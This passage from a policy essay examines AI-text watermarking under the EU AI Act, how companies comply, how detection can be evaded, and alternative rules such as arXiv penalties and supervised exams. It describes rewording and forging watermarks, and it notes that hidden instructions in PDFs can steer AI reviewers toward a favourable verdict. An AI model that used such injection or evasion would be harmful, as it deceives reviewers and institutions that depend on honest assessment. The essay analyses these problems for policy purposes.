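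Schneier and Sanders doubt that AI detection can keep working, so they expect that magazines wanting only human work will eventually have to limit submissions to authors they trust. This would remove the incentive to disguise a text, but it would also shut out unknown writers, however good their stories. Schneier and Sanders suggest that magazines could instead accept stories that disclose AI assistance, and use AI to help judge their originality, fit and quality. Unknown writers could then submit, though authors who expect editors to think less of declared AI use would still have a reason to hide it.

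AI text appears in newspapers even though they have paid editors and usually know who is writing for them. Researchers at the University of Maryland ran the AI detector Pangram on 186,000 articles that 1,500 American newspapers published in the summer of 2025 and found AI text in more than 9%, or about 17,000. Columbia Journalism Review's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future*, which covers the study, reports that they also found it in the opinion sections of the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*. Some of this text may have been within the papers' rules, and the figure doesn't show that the articles were bad. Because Pangram detected the text, the writers had either not disguised it or disguised it poorly, as one would expect if they didn't think anyone would run a detector.

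## What evasion means for laws that require watermarks

Newspaper writers who expect nobody to run a detector have little reason to disguise AI text. Since August 2026, European Union law has required AI companies to mark such text, whether or not anybody checks for the mark. A student or journalist who rewords the text afterwards does not breach this requirement. Such a law has to be worth having even though users can remove the marks.

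### What the EU requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies whose systems generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. The marks must work reliably, survive changes to the content and be readable across different systems, but only to the extent that current technology allows for that kind of content at a reasonable cost. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the Act exempts systems that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter what the user puts in.

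The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment passed in July gave systems already on the market until 2 December (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to Faegre Drinker (2026).

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), a voluntary code that independent experts wrote for the EU, gives the details. Images, audio, video and document files generally need both a signed label in the file's metadata and an invisible watermark. Plain text can't carry metadata, so a watermark is enough. Very short text is exempt. Text of more than 200 tokens (about 150 words) needs a watermark even though, according to the Code, the mark may be less reliable there than in very long text. To compensate, a company may let only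 verified experts use its test for text watermarks.

About 190 organisations had signed the Code by mid-August, according to Anthropic. Information Age's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text* reports that they include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Signing makes enforcement more predictable. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page, enforcement will focus on whether signatories keep to the Code. However, the Code states that keeping to it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

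Article 50(2) does not specify how much rewording a mark must survive. Until recognised benchmarks exist, the Code lets signatories rely on their own documented tests, which national authorities can review. OpenAI's mark could therefore comply if nobody can do much better at a reasonable cost, even though its test found the mark in only 17% of passages after a quarter of the words had changed. Stronger marks, such as the one Mistral published in December, may raise the standard, because the duty depends on what current technology allows.

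On 20 July, the Commission also published guidelines on Article 50. They were to apply only after formal adoption in all languages, according to the Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026). By 5 November, the page for its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) offered 23 language versions.

Article 50(4) requires those who publish AI content to visibly disclose deepfakes and AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest. The European Commission notes an exception for text that a person has reviewed and for which somebody holds editorial responsibility. A newspaper can therefore print an AI-written article without a label if an editor has reviewed it and the paper takes editorial responsibility for it, though the text may still contain the invisible watermark.

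California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text, and it requires companies that license out their models to make licensees keep the marking function. China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, cover text, mainly through visible notices and file metadata. They forbid anyone to maliciously delete, alter or forge a label, or to supply tools for doing so. Such a ban would be hard to apply to text watermarks, because any thorough revision weakens the mark. A court would have to decide whether the writer was revising the text or hiding its origin, and writers often do both.

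### How Anthropic and OpenAI comply

Anthropic marks text from its Claude models worldwide because it has no "durable way to scope it by region". The United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* suggests that a single system is also simpler and cheaper than two, so a European rule in effect applies to users in Singapore and São Paulo. By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models that add the watermark, including some released long before the law took effect. The mark is unreliable for six of the older models in some developers' configurations.

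OpenAI chose a narrower roll-out in October, marking text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex for eligible users in the EU. Rijo quotes the company as saying this gives it "room to learn from real-world use and feedback". Companies that build products on OpenAI's models through its programming interface (API) get unmarked text unless they turn the mark on.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
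| Text in its own apps | Marked worldwide | Marked for eligible users in the EU |
| Text through the API | Marked | Marked only if the customer opts in |
| Who can test text | Eligible organisations, including schools and newsrooms, and some businesses | Approved researchers and expert organisations |
| Public check for other content | Files with a signed label | Images and audio |

OpenAI had developed a text watermark years earlier without releasing it. In 2024 it called getting around that mark "trivial" (The Decoder, 2024) and worried about the effect on non-native English speakers who use ChatGPT to improve their writing. The mark it released in 2026 also fades quickly when the text is edited. The law seems to have influenced the company's decision to release a watermark more than the technology did.

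OpenAI's opt-in passes some legal responsibility to its customers. A company that sells a writing app in the EU is itself the provider of an AI system and has to ensure the app's output carries a mark. A humanizer company that serves only customers outside the EU has no such duty and no reason to turn the mark on. Anthropic's approach closes this gap for its own models, but not for open models, which anyone can run without a watermark.

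Software for stripping the signed labels from files already existed when Anthropic announced its plans, according to the United Nations University, and programs that claim to strip watermarks from text appeared within weeks. Sellers can easily make that claim because customers without access to Anthropic's test can't check whether the programs work.

### What a mark reveals

Suppose a university runs such a test on 1,000 essays of about 300 words, 200 of them written by AI. OpenAI's watermarked models wrote 100 of those, and models whose output the test can't recognise wrote the rest. Students hand in 50 of the watermarked essays unchanged and replace a quarter of the words in the other 50. By OpenAI's figures, the test would catch 92% of the unchanged essays and 17% of the altered ones, and wrongly flag 1% of the remaining 900 essays.

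The university then gets about 64 flags, 46 of them for unchanged copies. The test finds only eight or nine of the 50 altered essays. A flag raises the probability that AI wrote an essay from 20% to about 87%, but a negative result lowers it only to about 15%. The test therefore mainly catches students who didn't try to hide their use of AI.

A positive result also gives little evidence of how the person used AI. EU law exempts standard editing, but a watermark built into a model works the same way whatever the user asked for. Stan (2026) complained in *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one* that Claude marks the grammar corrections that the law exempts.

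The complaint looks exaggerated because pure proofreading leaves hardly any mark, though heavier help leaves a stronger one. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* gives the example of public relations staff who have Claude clean up or translate a press release that a person drafted. If a chemist writes a paper in Spanish and has Claude translate it into English, the translation carries as strong a mark as a paper Claude invented.

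The opposite case matters more to a teacher. A student who takes the thesis, argument and outline from a chatbot but writes every sentence themselves hands in an essay with no watermark. The watermark depends on who chose the words, so it can't show the teacher that the ideas came from a chatbot.

### Who may run the test

The Code generally calls for companies to offer a free way to check for their marks, according to the law firm PLMJ. IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news media, notes that this can be a public specification, software or an online service that others can use to build automated checks. Fact-checkers could then check images without uploading them to each company's site. For text, however, the Code allows companies to restrict less reliable tests to specialists.

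OpenAI uses this exception. Anyone can use its tool for images and audio, as OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes, but researchers and expert organisations have to apply to use the text test. OpenAI decides case by case, citing the risk of missed marks and false positives. Abu-Fadel (2026) notes in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* that a newsroom could qualify if it meets OpenAI's criteria. Anthropic's test is in private preview, and eligible organisations include regulators, the police, media, fact-checkers and educational organisations.

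An open test would help teachers and readers, but it would also help people evade detection. When OpenAI replaced a tenth of the words in its test passages, the checker still caught 66% of them. A student who can't run the test faces that risk with a lightly edited text, while one who can run it can discard any version that gets caught. If each version had an independent 66% chance of being caught, the chance of five in a row being caught would be only 13%. Deterrence in the earlier essay example required a detection rate of about 24%, so free access to the test could make detection too rare to deter students.

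The real gain would be smaller, because versions of the same text share most of their words and tend to pass or fail together. Restricting access to the test also protects it only against people who make minimal changes, since somebody who has a tool rewrite every sentence doesn't need to check the result.

A closed test doesn't help most of the people affected, such as a reader who wants to check whether AI wrote an article. *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, points out that only the company that holds the key can run the test, so nobody can confirm a result independently, and writers can't see whether their own text carries a mark. A student accused because of a watermark would have to trust the company and the university.

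Giving institutions access to watermark tests is a reasonable compromise if accused students and authors get it too. A university could run the test, limit how often each person uses it, and let anyone accused have the text retested along with earlier drafts. The university would still depend on several companies, each with its own key, test and conditions of access.

### The case for marking anyway

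Defenders of watermarking can accept all this and still support the law, because most people who use AI don't hide it. Turnitin reports many undisguised essays, and Wikipedia's volunteers still find articles containing chatbot formatting code. A watermark identifies such text without a style detector's risk of bias against non-native speakers.

A company that marks its text voluntarily may lose customers who would prefer an unmarked chatbot. A legal duty also makes this risk much smaller, because the company's large competitors have to mark their text too. OpenAI's decision to leave text outside the EU unmarked by default suggests that this protection works only where the law applies.

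Watermarks are better for measuring AI use in bulk than for judging individual texts. Suppose researchers test 10,000 news articles of about 300 words and the checker flags 1,010. With the detection rate of 92% and a false positive rate of 1%, they can infer that about 1,000 articles are watermarked, because the test would catch 920 of those and wrongly flag 90 of the other 9,000. They can't tell which 90 are wrong, but they don't need to know that to estimate the total. This method would improve on the word counts that He and Bu used, because authors who stop writing "delve" would hardly change the result. It also works with a closed test, since only the researchers need access.

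The estimate holds only if people leave the marks intact. If the writers of the 1,000 marked articles replaced a quarter of the words, the test would flag about 260 articles, and the researchers would infer that fewer than 200 carried the mark. AI use would seem to have fallen by more than 80% even though it had not changed.

Defenders also argue that marks make deception more expensive. Someone who runs hundreds of junk websites now has to pay for a rewriting step or use a weaker unmarked model, and some of them won't bother. The Code's preamble lists misinformation, manipulation at scale, fraud and impersonation among the risks of AI content. But a fraudster who writes one convincing letter can reword it in minutes, and many social media posts are too short to need a mark. Marks therefore mostly hinder careless bulk publishing, which is worth discouraging, and hardly affect targeted deception.

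This case is modest, but it doesn't depend on the mark being hard to evade. A commenter on the forum post *Is text watermarking a lost cause?* who had once analysed audio watermarks similarly thought that those were a lost cause technically but would stay "viable socially and legally for quite some time".

### When a mark leads to punishment

The EU law by itself gives users little reason to remove a watermark, because it doesn't penalize text that carries one. But if a school, journal or platform began to reject watermarked text, everyone who wanted to use AI there would have a reason to reword the text or switch to a model that doesn't add a watermark. Platforms have already begun to act on signs of AI. Axios reports that the newsletter host Substack has built the Pangram detector into its service, and that LinkedIn is testing a button for reporting posts that seem like AI slop.

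The rewording would not improve the text, and it would spoil the watermark for other uses. Researchers who measure AI use in news articles and fact-checkers who look for careless copying depend on people having no reason to tamper with the watermark, so a few strict institutions could damage a signal that many others use.

Punishment also requires stronger evidence than measurement does. The same forum commenter notes that a court case, a threatening letter and an internal rule each require a different standard of proof. OpenAI's published rates assume 1% false positives. At Washington State University, that would again mean nearly 1,500 false flags a term. A stricter threshold would prevent most of them but would miss more AI text. The table estimates the effect for OpenAI's unedited psychology passages, assuming that the scores of marked and unmarked texts follow bell curves of equal width.

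| False positive rate | Caught at 200 tokens | Caught at 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (OpenAI's figures) | 80% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 53% | 81% |
| 0.01% | 29% | 60% |

At a false positive rate of 0.01%, the university would wrongly flag at most about 15 assessments a term, but it would miss 40% of unedited 400-token passages and a far larger share of edited ones. Detection would work better on longer essays, so a strict threshold suits a dissertation but makes little sense for a discussion post.

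A low false positive rate also doesn't protect people who used AI in a permitted way. The chemist whose translated paper carries a full-strength mark would face an investigation at a journal that allows language help, while a colleague who had a chatbot write a paper and then disguised it would not. The chemist would be safest hiding the permitted help, as would researchers whose AI-polished abstracts set off style detectors. OpenAI's 2024 worry about non-native speakers applies here, because they are more likely than others to have an AI model translate or rework their prose.

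Forgery is a further risk. According to the United Nations University, researchers at ETH Zurich put false watermarks on human-written text for less than $50, with a success rate above 80%. They attacked earlier watermarking schemes that people had thought secure, so the result doesn't show that anyone can forge the marks in Claude or ChatGPT. But the more a mark can harm a writer, the more reason someone has to forge one, for instance to discredit a leaked document or a rival's paper. False-positive calculations don't account for forgery, because they cover only accidental matches.

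The United Nations University worries most about the people who act on a result. Anthropic explains the limits on its help page, but a professor or hiring manager may never read it, and Article 50(2) doesn't require them to know what a mark can prove. The Code asks companies to present test results clearly, which can help careful professors but can't stop others from treating a positive result as proof of cheating.

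A disclosure rule can make better use of a watermark. A journal that lets authors declare AI use could test submissions for a watermark and question an author who declared nothing but whose text has one. An author who used Claude for translation and said so would have nothing to explain, and so no reason to remove the mark. This works only if declaring AI use does the author little harm, and the experiments on trust give reason to doubt that.

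### Compelled speech

In the United States, a law requiring text watermarks would also face a constitutional objection. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak, and courts have applied it to compulsory disclosures. A critic could argue that a mandatory watermark makes a company put a government message in every answer its product gives, and that users pass the message on without seeing it whenever they publish text that a chatbot translated or edited.

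Defenders would rely on the Supreme Court's ruling in Zauderer (1985), which lets the government require businesses to include "purely factual and uncontroversial information" in their advertising if the rule isn't unduly burdensome. Whether AI produced a text is a matter of fact, and an invisible watermark takes up no space and doesn't change the text's meaning. It would avoid the problem a federal judge found in 2024 with a Californian law on election deepfakes. The judge blocked most of that law, partly because the label it required on parodies would have filled the whole screen in many videos.

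The critic still has two replies. First, chatbots write poems, political speeches and private letters, which are far from advertising, and in NIFLA v. Becerra (2018) the Supreme Court refused to extend the lenient test to notices that California required of pregnancy centres. Second, "AI produced this text" is not always a fact. If a person wrote a press release and Claude translated it, the mark is accurate only if readers take it to mean that an AI model processed the text at some point.

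Evasion would count against a watermark law in court. Unless the lenient test applies, the government must show that a rule directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary, even for commercial speech. A state that justified watermarks as a defence against fraud would have to explain how they would stop fraudsters, who could remove them by thoroughly rewording the text. It would have a stronger case if it claimed only to help readers and researchers recognise AI text that nobody has tried to hide.

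Whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech is also uncertain. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat it as protected. None of this affects Anthropic's worldwide watermarking of Claude's text, because the First Amendment restricts the government. An American who dislikes the watermark has no constitutional claim against the company and can only edit the text or use another model.

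## Rules that judge quality, volume or responsibility instead

A watermark can at best show that an AI model chose the words, while journals mainly want to know whether the findings are true. Some institutions have therefore tried rules that don't depend on where the wording came from. They judge the text itself, punish authors for errors they should have caught, limit how much each person may submit, or examine the person. People can game all of these rules, but doing so sometimes improves the text or benefits its author.

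### Judging the text

Google's search policy against mass-produced, unoriginal pages applies no matter who or what wrote them. A site owner gains nothing from having a humanizer reword such pages, because they are still unoriginal. The owner can still try to make them look useful to Google's ranking software, as website owners did long before chatbots. A quality rule removes the reason to hide a text's origin, but it works only as well as the judge can detect faked quality, which the rule gives people a reason to produce.

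Careful judging takes time, as Wiki Education's staff found when they spent a month on 178 flagged articles. Careful readers also miss some faults. A commenter on Schneier on Security argued that a journal that can't recognize a good paper without knowing its author is a bad journal. Another replied that reviewers are scarce, and that AI can fabricate measurements and images to fit any theory, so only repeating the study would expose the fraud. That is a fair objection to relying on quality rules, but a ban on AI text wouldn't help either, since an author can describe fabricated measurements in their own words.

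Institutions can save time by having AI do the judging. According to Schneier and Sanders, courts use it to process filings, employers to review applications and teachers to grade papers. But writers can then tailor their text to the AI. ICML caught reviewers who used LLMs by hiding instructions in its PDFs that the models followed, and an author could use the same method to get a good verdict from an AI reviewer. An AI grader may also favour the kind of prose that AI models write, so students could get better grades by sounding more like a chatbot. Schneier and Sanders don't expect the AI that institutions use to defend themselves ever to win this contest outright.

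In education, marking for quality can push students towards AI even if they would prefer not to use it. *Making AI work for students* (Fleming and Harrison-Graves, 2026) describes students who felt pressured to use AI because it saved time or seemed the surest way to a good grade, though they weren't confident that it would help them learn. Wonkhe's *Trained to stop learning* (2026) reports that students submit work they can't fully explain because assessments reward production over understanding. Marks for unsupervised work also depend partly on money. *The perfect storm*, a 2026 report by the UK's quality agency for higher education, points to the gap between students who can afford the most powerful tools and those who can't.

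### Penalties for unchecked errors

arXiv's one-year suspension, announced in May 2026, punishes carelessness with AI. Authors may still use AI as a tool. The reasoning, in a statement quoted by 404 Media, is that if a paper contains clear evidence that its authors didn't check an LLM's output, "we can't trust anything in the paper". An invented reference therefore counts as evidence about how the authors worked, including on the parts that a moderator can't check.

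According to CERN Courier, arXiv uses software to pick out suspect papers, and readers can file complaints about papers that got through. Suspended authors can ask for reinstatement after the year, but arXiv often accepts only peer-reviewed work from them, typically until they have submitted three such papers. It normally holds all co-authors responsible if they agreed to be listed, so even those who never used a chatbot have a reason to read the reference list. For teams of thousands, it leaves the main sanction to the collaboration.

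An accused author can answer this kind of evidence. A reference that looks invented may be a real one with a typing error, and the author can show this by producing the paper. A student with a high detector score has no comparable proof to offer.

The easiest way to avoid the penalty is to use software that checks whether references exist. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, tested 100 references from academic search tools and found that the tools almost never invent one, because they retrieve real papers and verify each citation with ordinary code. The remaining problems were small bibliographic errors and real papers cited for claims they don't support.

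An author who switches to such a tool produces a somewhat better paper, since readers can find every source. But the reference list then no longer shows whether the author has read the sources. Invented references are a sign of careless work, and software can remove them without making the author more careful. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed the penalty but feared that arXiv couldn't police it at scale. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier that control tools don't stay useful for long because AI changes and users adapt.

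### Claims that authors can defend

Mirończuk (2026), in *When disclosure rules are not enough*, proposes a more demanding standard than avoiding obvious errors. Authors should be able to understand, justify and defend each claim in their part of a paper, an ability Mirończuk calls "authorial warrant". They don't need to answer for a colleague's part or be able to produce every result from scratch without AI.

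A declaration of AI use can't establish this. Suppose two researchers both declare that a model suggested citations. One assesses every source and searches further. The other lets the model's list determine which evidence counts. Mirończuk calls the first use routine delegation and the second cognitive delegation, which is acceptable only if the author evaluates the result suitably, such as by testing code or comparing alternative interpretations of the data.

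Journals could ask authors to confirm that they followed good practice, but Mirończuk concedes that somebody willing to lie about using AI could lie about this too. Questioning authors live, without access to a model, is a better test, though nobody has yet measured how well it works or whether it is fair. A 20-minute conversation about each of the 40,363 papers that arXiv received in September 2026 would take about 13,450 hours, or a month of full-time work for about 84 people. Written questions would take less time, but a chatbot can answer those.

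The advantage of questioning is that preparing for it achieves much of the rule's purpose. An author who has AI write a paper and then studies it until they can defend every claim has met Mirończuk's standard, and a journal that cares about reliable findings has little reason to object.

Such a standard might also give authors less reason to conceal their use of AI. Mirończuk describes an experiment in which 402 Americans trusted a researcher less, and expected worse work, when the researcher delegated part of a project to a language model instead of a PhD student. The participants learned nothing about how the researcher had checked the model's output. An account of the checking might restore some of that trust.

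### Limits on volume

arXiv also limits how much each person can submit. It received 20,569 papers in September 2024 and nearly twice as many two years later, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. The September 2026 papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Writing a paper used to take long enough that moderators only had to restrain a few unusually prolific submitters. Since 1 October, arXiv has allowed each submitter two submissions a month, as a stopgap while it improves its moderation. Avasthi (2026), a critic of the limit, adds that rejected papers count towards it and that nobody may have more than three active submissions at a time.

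A limit on submissions can reward quality without anyone having to work out who wrote a paper. In an invented example, one author writes a single paper a month, with an 80% chance that it is sound, while another uses AI to produce ten, of which two are sound.

| Situation | Papers to moderate | Sound papers, on average |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 11 | 2.8 |
| Limit of two, prolific author submits the best | 3 | 2.8 |
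| Limit of two, prolific author picks at random | 3 | 1.2 |
| Limit of two, four colleagues submit the other eight | 11 | 2.8 |

The limit works best when authors know which of their papers are good, which requires having read them. Because a rejected paper uses up one of the two places, authors have a reason to find out which are good before submitting.

The last row shows the obvious way around the limit. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) points out that the limit applies to the person who submits a paper, not to all its authors, and expects large collaborations to take turns submitting. That does little harm if the papers are sound. Someone with a stack of unread AI-written papers would need colleagues willing to submit them, and those colleagues would risk a year's suspension under arXiv's rule on joint responsibility.

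Submissions nevertheless rose to a record of about 42,000 papers in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4% more than in September, compared with average growth of 2.8% a month over the previous two years, so the limit had no visible effect on the total. If arXiv made no exceptions, the October papers came from at least 21,000 submitters. A limit on each person can't do much about growth that comes from more people submitting one or two papers each. It may still have spared moderators some papers from the most prolific submitters, which the total wouldn't show, and one month is little evidence.

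Avasthi objects to the principle. AI tools and automated laboratories can take researchers from a question to a result in days, but arXiv now sets the pace of publication by how much time its volunteers have. This is a real problem for someone who regularly produces three sound papers a month, because the unpublished ones pile up. Someone who does so only once has to wait just a few weeks.

### What the effort of writing used to show

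Until recently, the difficulty of writing limited how much people submitted, even without rules. According to Schneier and Sanders, newspapers are now flooded with AI-generated letters, legislators with AI-generated comments, and courts with AI-generated filings, particularly from people who represent themselves.

Because letters were hard to write, a well-written one also showed that the sender cared. Suppose that 100 people in a district care strongly about a bill and would spend up to two hours on a letter, while 900 care mildly and would spend up to ten minutes. A letter takes an hour for the half of each group who write easily and four hours for the others. The legislator then gets 50 letters, all from people who care strongly. If AI cuts the time to five minutes for everyone, 1,000 letters arrive, and their number no longer shows how strongly people feel.

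A perfectly enforced ban on AI letters would bring back the original 50, but it would again silence the 50 people who care strongly and find writing hard. Schneier and Sanders welcome AI assistance for this reason, since wealthy people have always been able to hire writers. An hour-long public meeting would attract all 100 people who care strongly, whether or not they write easily, although it would exclude people who can't get away from work. An institution that used writing to test commitment can often switch to a more direct test, and then it has no reason to care who wrote the letters.

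A polished cover letter used to show some interest in the job and some skill in writing. Schneier and Sanders see no problem with applicants using AI to improve a letter, but object to using it to lie about their experience or cheat in an interview. An employer who needs a good writer can have candidates write under supervision.

### Examining the student

Supervision is also the most direct way for a university to find out what a student can do. England's higher education regulator, the Office for Students, and the sector body Advance HE examined the issue between June and September 2026. The Office for Students' *Making AI work for students* (2026), which contains the finding on unsupervised work that Goldbach cited, also reports that universities usually can't tell for certain whether a student followed their AI policy, and that students are often unclear about what it allows. It concludes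 that secure assessments, designed to prevent AI use, will often be the most effective.

McVitty (2026) reports in *OfS and Advance HE assess the state of the sector for AI* that the research consisted of round tables, workshops and interviews. It therefore documents what staff and students have experienced but doesn't measure how often students pass off AI work as their own. McVitty, who edits the higher education site Wonkhe, found the conclusions fairly obvious and wanted more help on how universities should put them into practice.

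The change would be large. The think tank Policy Exchange sent freedom of information requests to 120 UK universities in 2024 and found that 78% relied on remote online exams for marks that count, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban all remote unsupervised tests ‘immediately’, urges report*. *The Guardian* summarized the regulator's advice as a return to traditional exams and in-person presentations. Rust (2026), in *Don’t throw the formative baby out with the AI-tainted bathwater*, replied that the advice doesn't mean scrapping coursework. Fleming and Harrison-Graves, who work for the two organisations, also mention performances and practical tests. They cite the University of Bath, which requires every assessment either to take place in a closed, AI-free setting or to assume that students will use AI. As at Sydney, students have no need to hide AI use in the open assessments and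 little chance to do so in the closed ones.

Cheating in a supervised exam requires a smuggled device or an impersonator, and invigilators can look for both. But an exam tests only what a student can write in a few hours, which leaves out much of what a long essay teaches. Goldbach, whose company sells software that documents the writing process, argues that oral exams favour students who think quickly and speak comfortably over those who think slowly and write well. Goldbach wants universities to assess drafts, arguing that a paraphrasing tool can't fake a history of thought. However, autotypers already fake the typing history, so drafts are better evidence if somebody also talks to the student about them.

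Teachers wouldn't have to talk to every student. In the earlier essay example, a 23% chance of exposure was enough to deter a student from hiding AI use. If a 15-minute conversation always exposed students who didn't understand their essays, a teacher with 200 students could question 46 at random, which would take 11.5 hours. If it exposed only 70% of such students, the teacher would have to question 66, which would take 16.5 hours.

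Questioning students whose essays a detector has flagged finds many more undisguised AI essays than questioning students at random, but it may find no more of the disguised ones. In the example with 1,000 essays, the detector's 98 flags included 80 plain AI essays and 10 of the 100 rewritten ones. Questioning 98 students at random would also reach about 10 of the rewritten essays. Using a humanizer doesn't lower a student's chance of being picked at random.

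Students could respond by studying an AI-written essay until they could discuss it. If that takes 5 units of effort on top of the 2 for producing and rewriting the text, the total of 7 is still less than the 10 needed to write the essay. These students would learn the subject without practising how to build an argument from scratch. A history teacher might accept that, but a writing teacher would need a supervised writing test.

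### When origin is the point

Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *AI content detection in the emerging information ecosystem*, argue that the reasons for wanting to know whether AI produced something "don't hinge on the quality of the content". Both people and AI can produce useful or misleading work. But law, education, news and politics depend on institutions that give people grounds to trust human authors, and AI content escapes these institutions by letting people present work they didn't produce and may not understand or even have read, and by letting one person produce vastly more than before.

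Both problems are real, but rules that don't depend on whether AI wrote the text can partly address each. Questioning people about their work shows whether they understand it, and a submission limit restricts how much they submit. The argument for a ban is strongest where an institution wants people to do something themselves and the text is only a record that they did it.

Learning is the clearest case in which the quality of the work isn't enough to judge by. Mirończuk summarizes a randomized study in which undergraduates with unrestricted access to ChatGPT scored lower on a test 45 days later than those who studied in traditional ways. In another experiment, ChatGPT improved people's creative problem-solving, but the advantage disappeared once they worked alone. Those who came up with their own ideas before using ChatGPT did best on the later task. Good work done with AI is therefore weak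 evidence of what a student can do without it, and students who submit equally good essays can have learned very different amounts.

A chatbot could make a witness statement clearer, but it could also add a detail the witness didn't see. Even if the detail happened to be true, it would be worthless as testimony. The court can't solve this by judging the statement's accuracy, because it is hearing the witness to find out what happened.

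A conference could generate AI reviews itself, so it asks people to review papers because it wants their independent judgement. If three reviewers all paste in the same model's opinion, the conference gets one judgement three times, including any mistakes. Rating each review separately wouldn't expose this repetition, and at ICML those ratings were nearly the same under the ban and the more permissive policy. Researchers seem to distinguish between AI that helps a reviewer and AI that replaces one. In a *Nature* survey of 5,229 academics that Mirończuk cites, more than 60% rejected having AI write the initial review report, while 57% accepted using it to assist a reviewer, for instance by answering questions about the manuscript.

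In all three cases, the institution cares where the knowledge or judgement came from, and the wording is only indirect evidence of that. Avasthi's post against arXiv's limit begins with a note that Claude organized the author's complaints into a draft, which Avasthi then argued with and revised. Readers learn that the opinions are Avasthi's even though some of the wording may be Claude's. A detector might flag the post, but it would pass a review written by someone who took every criticism from a chatbot and wrote each sentence by hand. Similarly, Schneier and Sanders don't object to citizens who use AI to express their own views in letters to legislators, but they do object to lobbyists who generate many letters and present them as the opinions of separate people.

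In these settings, a rule about quality can't replace a rule about who or what wrote the text, because even a perfect text could lack what the institution asked for. Detectors can't reliably enforce a rule about authorship, but people can still learn from it what is expected of them. Many ICML reviewers who didn't use an LLM gave the policy as their reason. Institutions that want more than voluntary compliance have to examine the person who submits the text.

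The table compares what different institutions need to know, the most direct way to find out, and what someone would have to do to get around that check.

| Setting | What the institution needs to know | Most direct check | What evasion would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia | Whether sources support the claims | Read the sources | Citing sources that reviewers can't get |
| Search engine | Whether a page helps the searcher | Judge its usefulness and originality | Imitating a useful page |
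| Preprint server | Whether authors checked their work | Penalties for clear errors, with a limit on submissions | Software that checks references, and colleagues willing to submit papers |
| Journal | Whether the findings hold up | Examine the data and question the authors | Fabricating data consistently |
| University course | What the student can do | Supervised work or questions about coursework | A hidden device or an impersonator, or learning the material |
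| Court | What the witness saw | Cross-examination | A lie that survives questioning |
| Peer review | The reviewer's own judgement | Discussion with the other reviewers | Understanding the paper well enough to discuss it |
| Legislature | How many people hold a view, and how strongly | Meetings with constituents | Recruiting real people to attend |
| Magazine for human fiction | Whether a person wrote the story | Accept only authors the editors trust | Abusing that trust |

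The checks on courses and peer review are the hardest to pass without doing some of the work. The fiction magazine is the least protected, because a writer who can discuss an AI-written story fluently has still deceived its readers.
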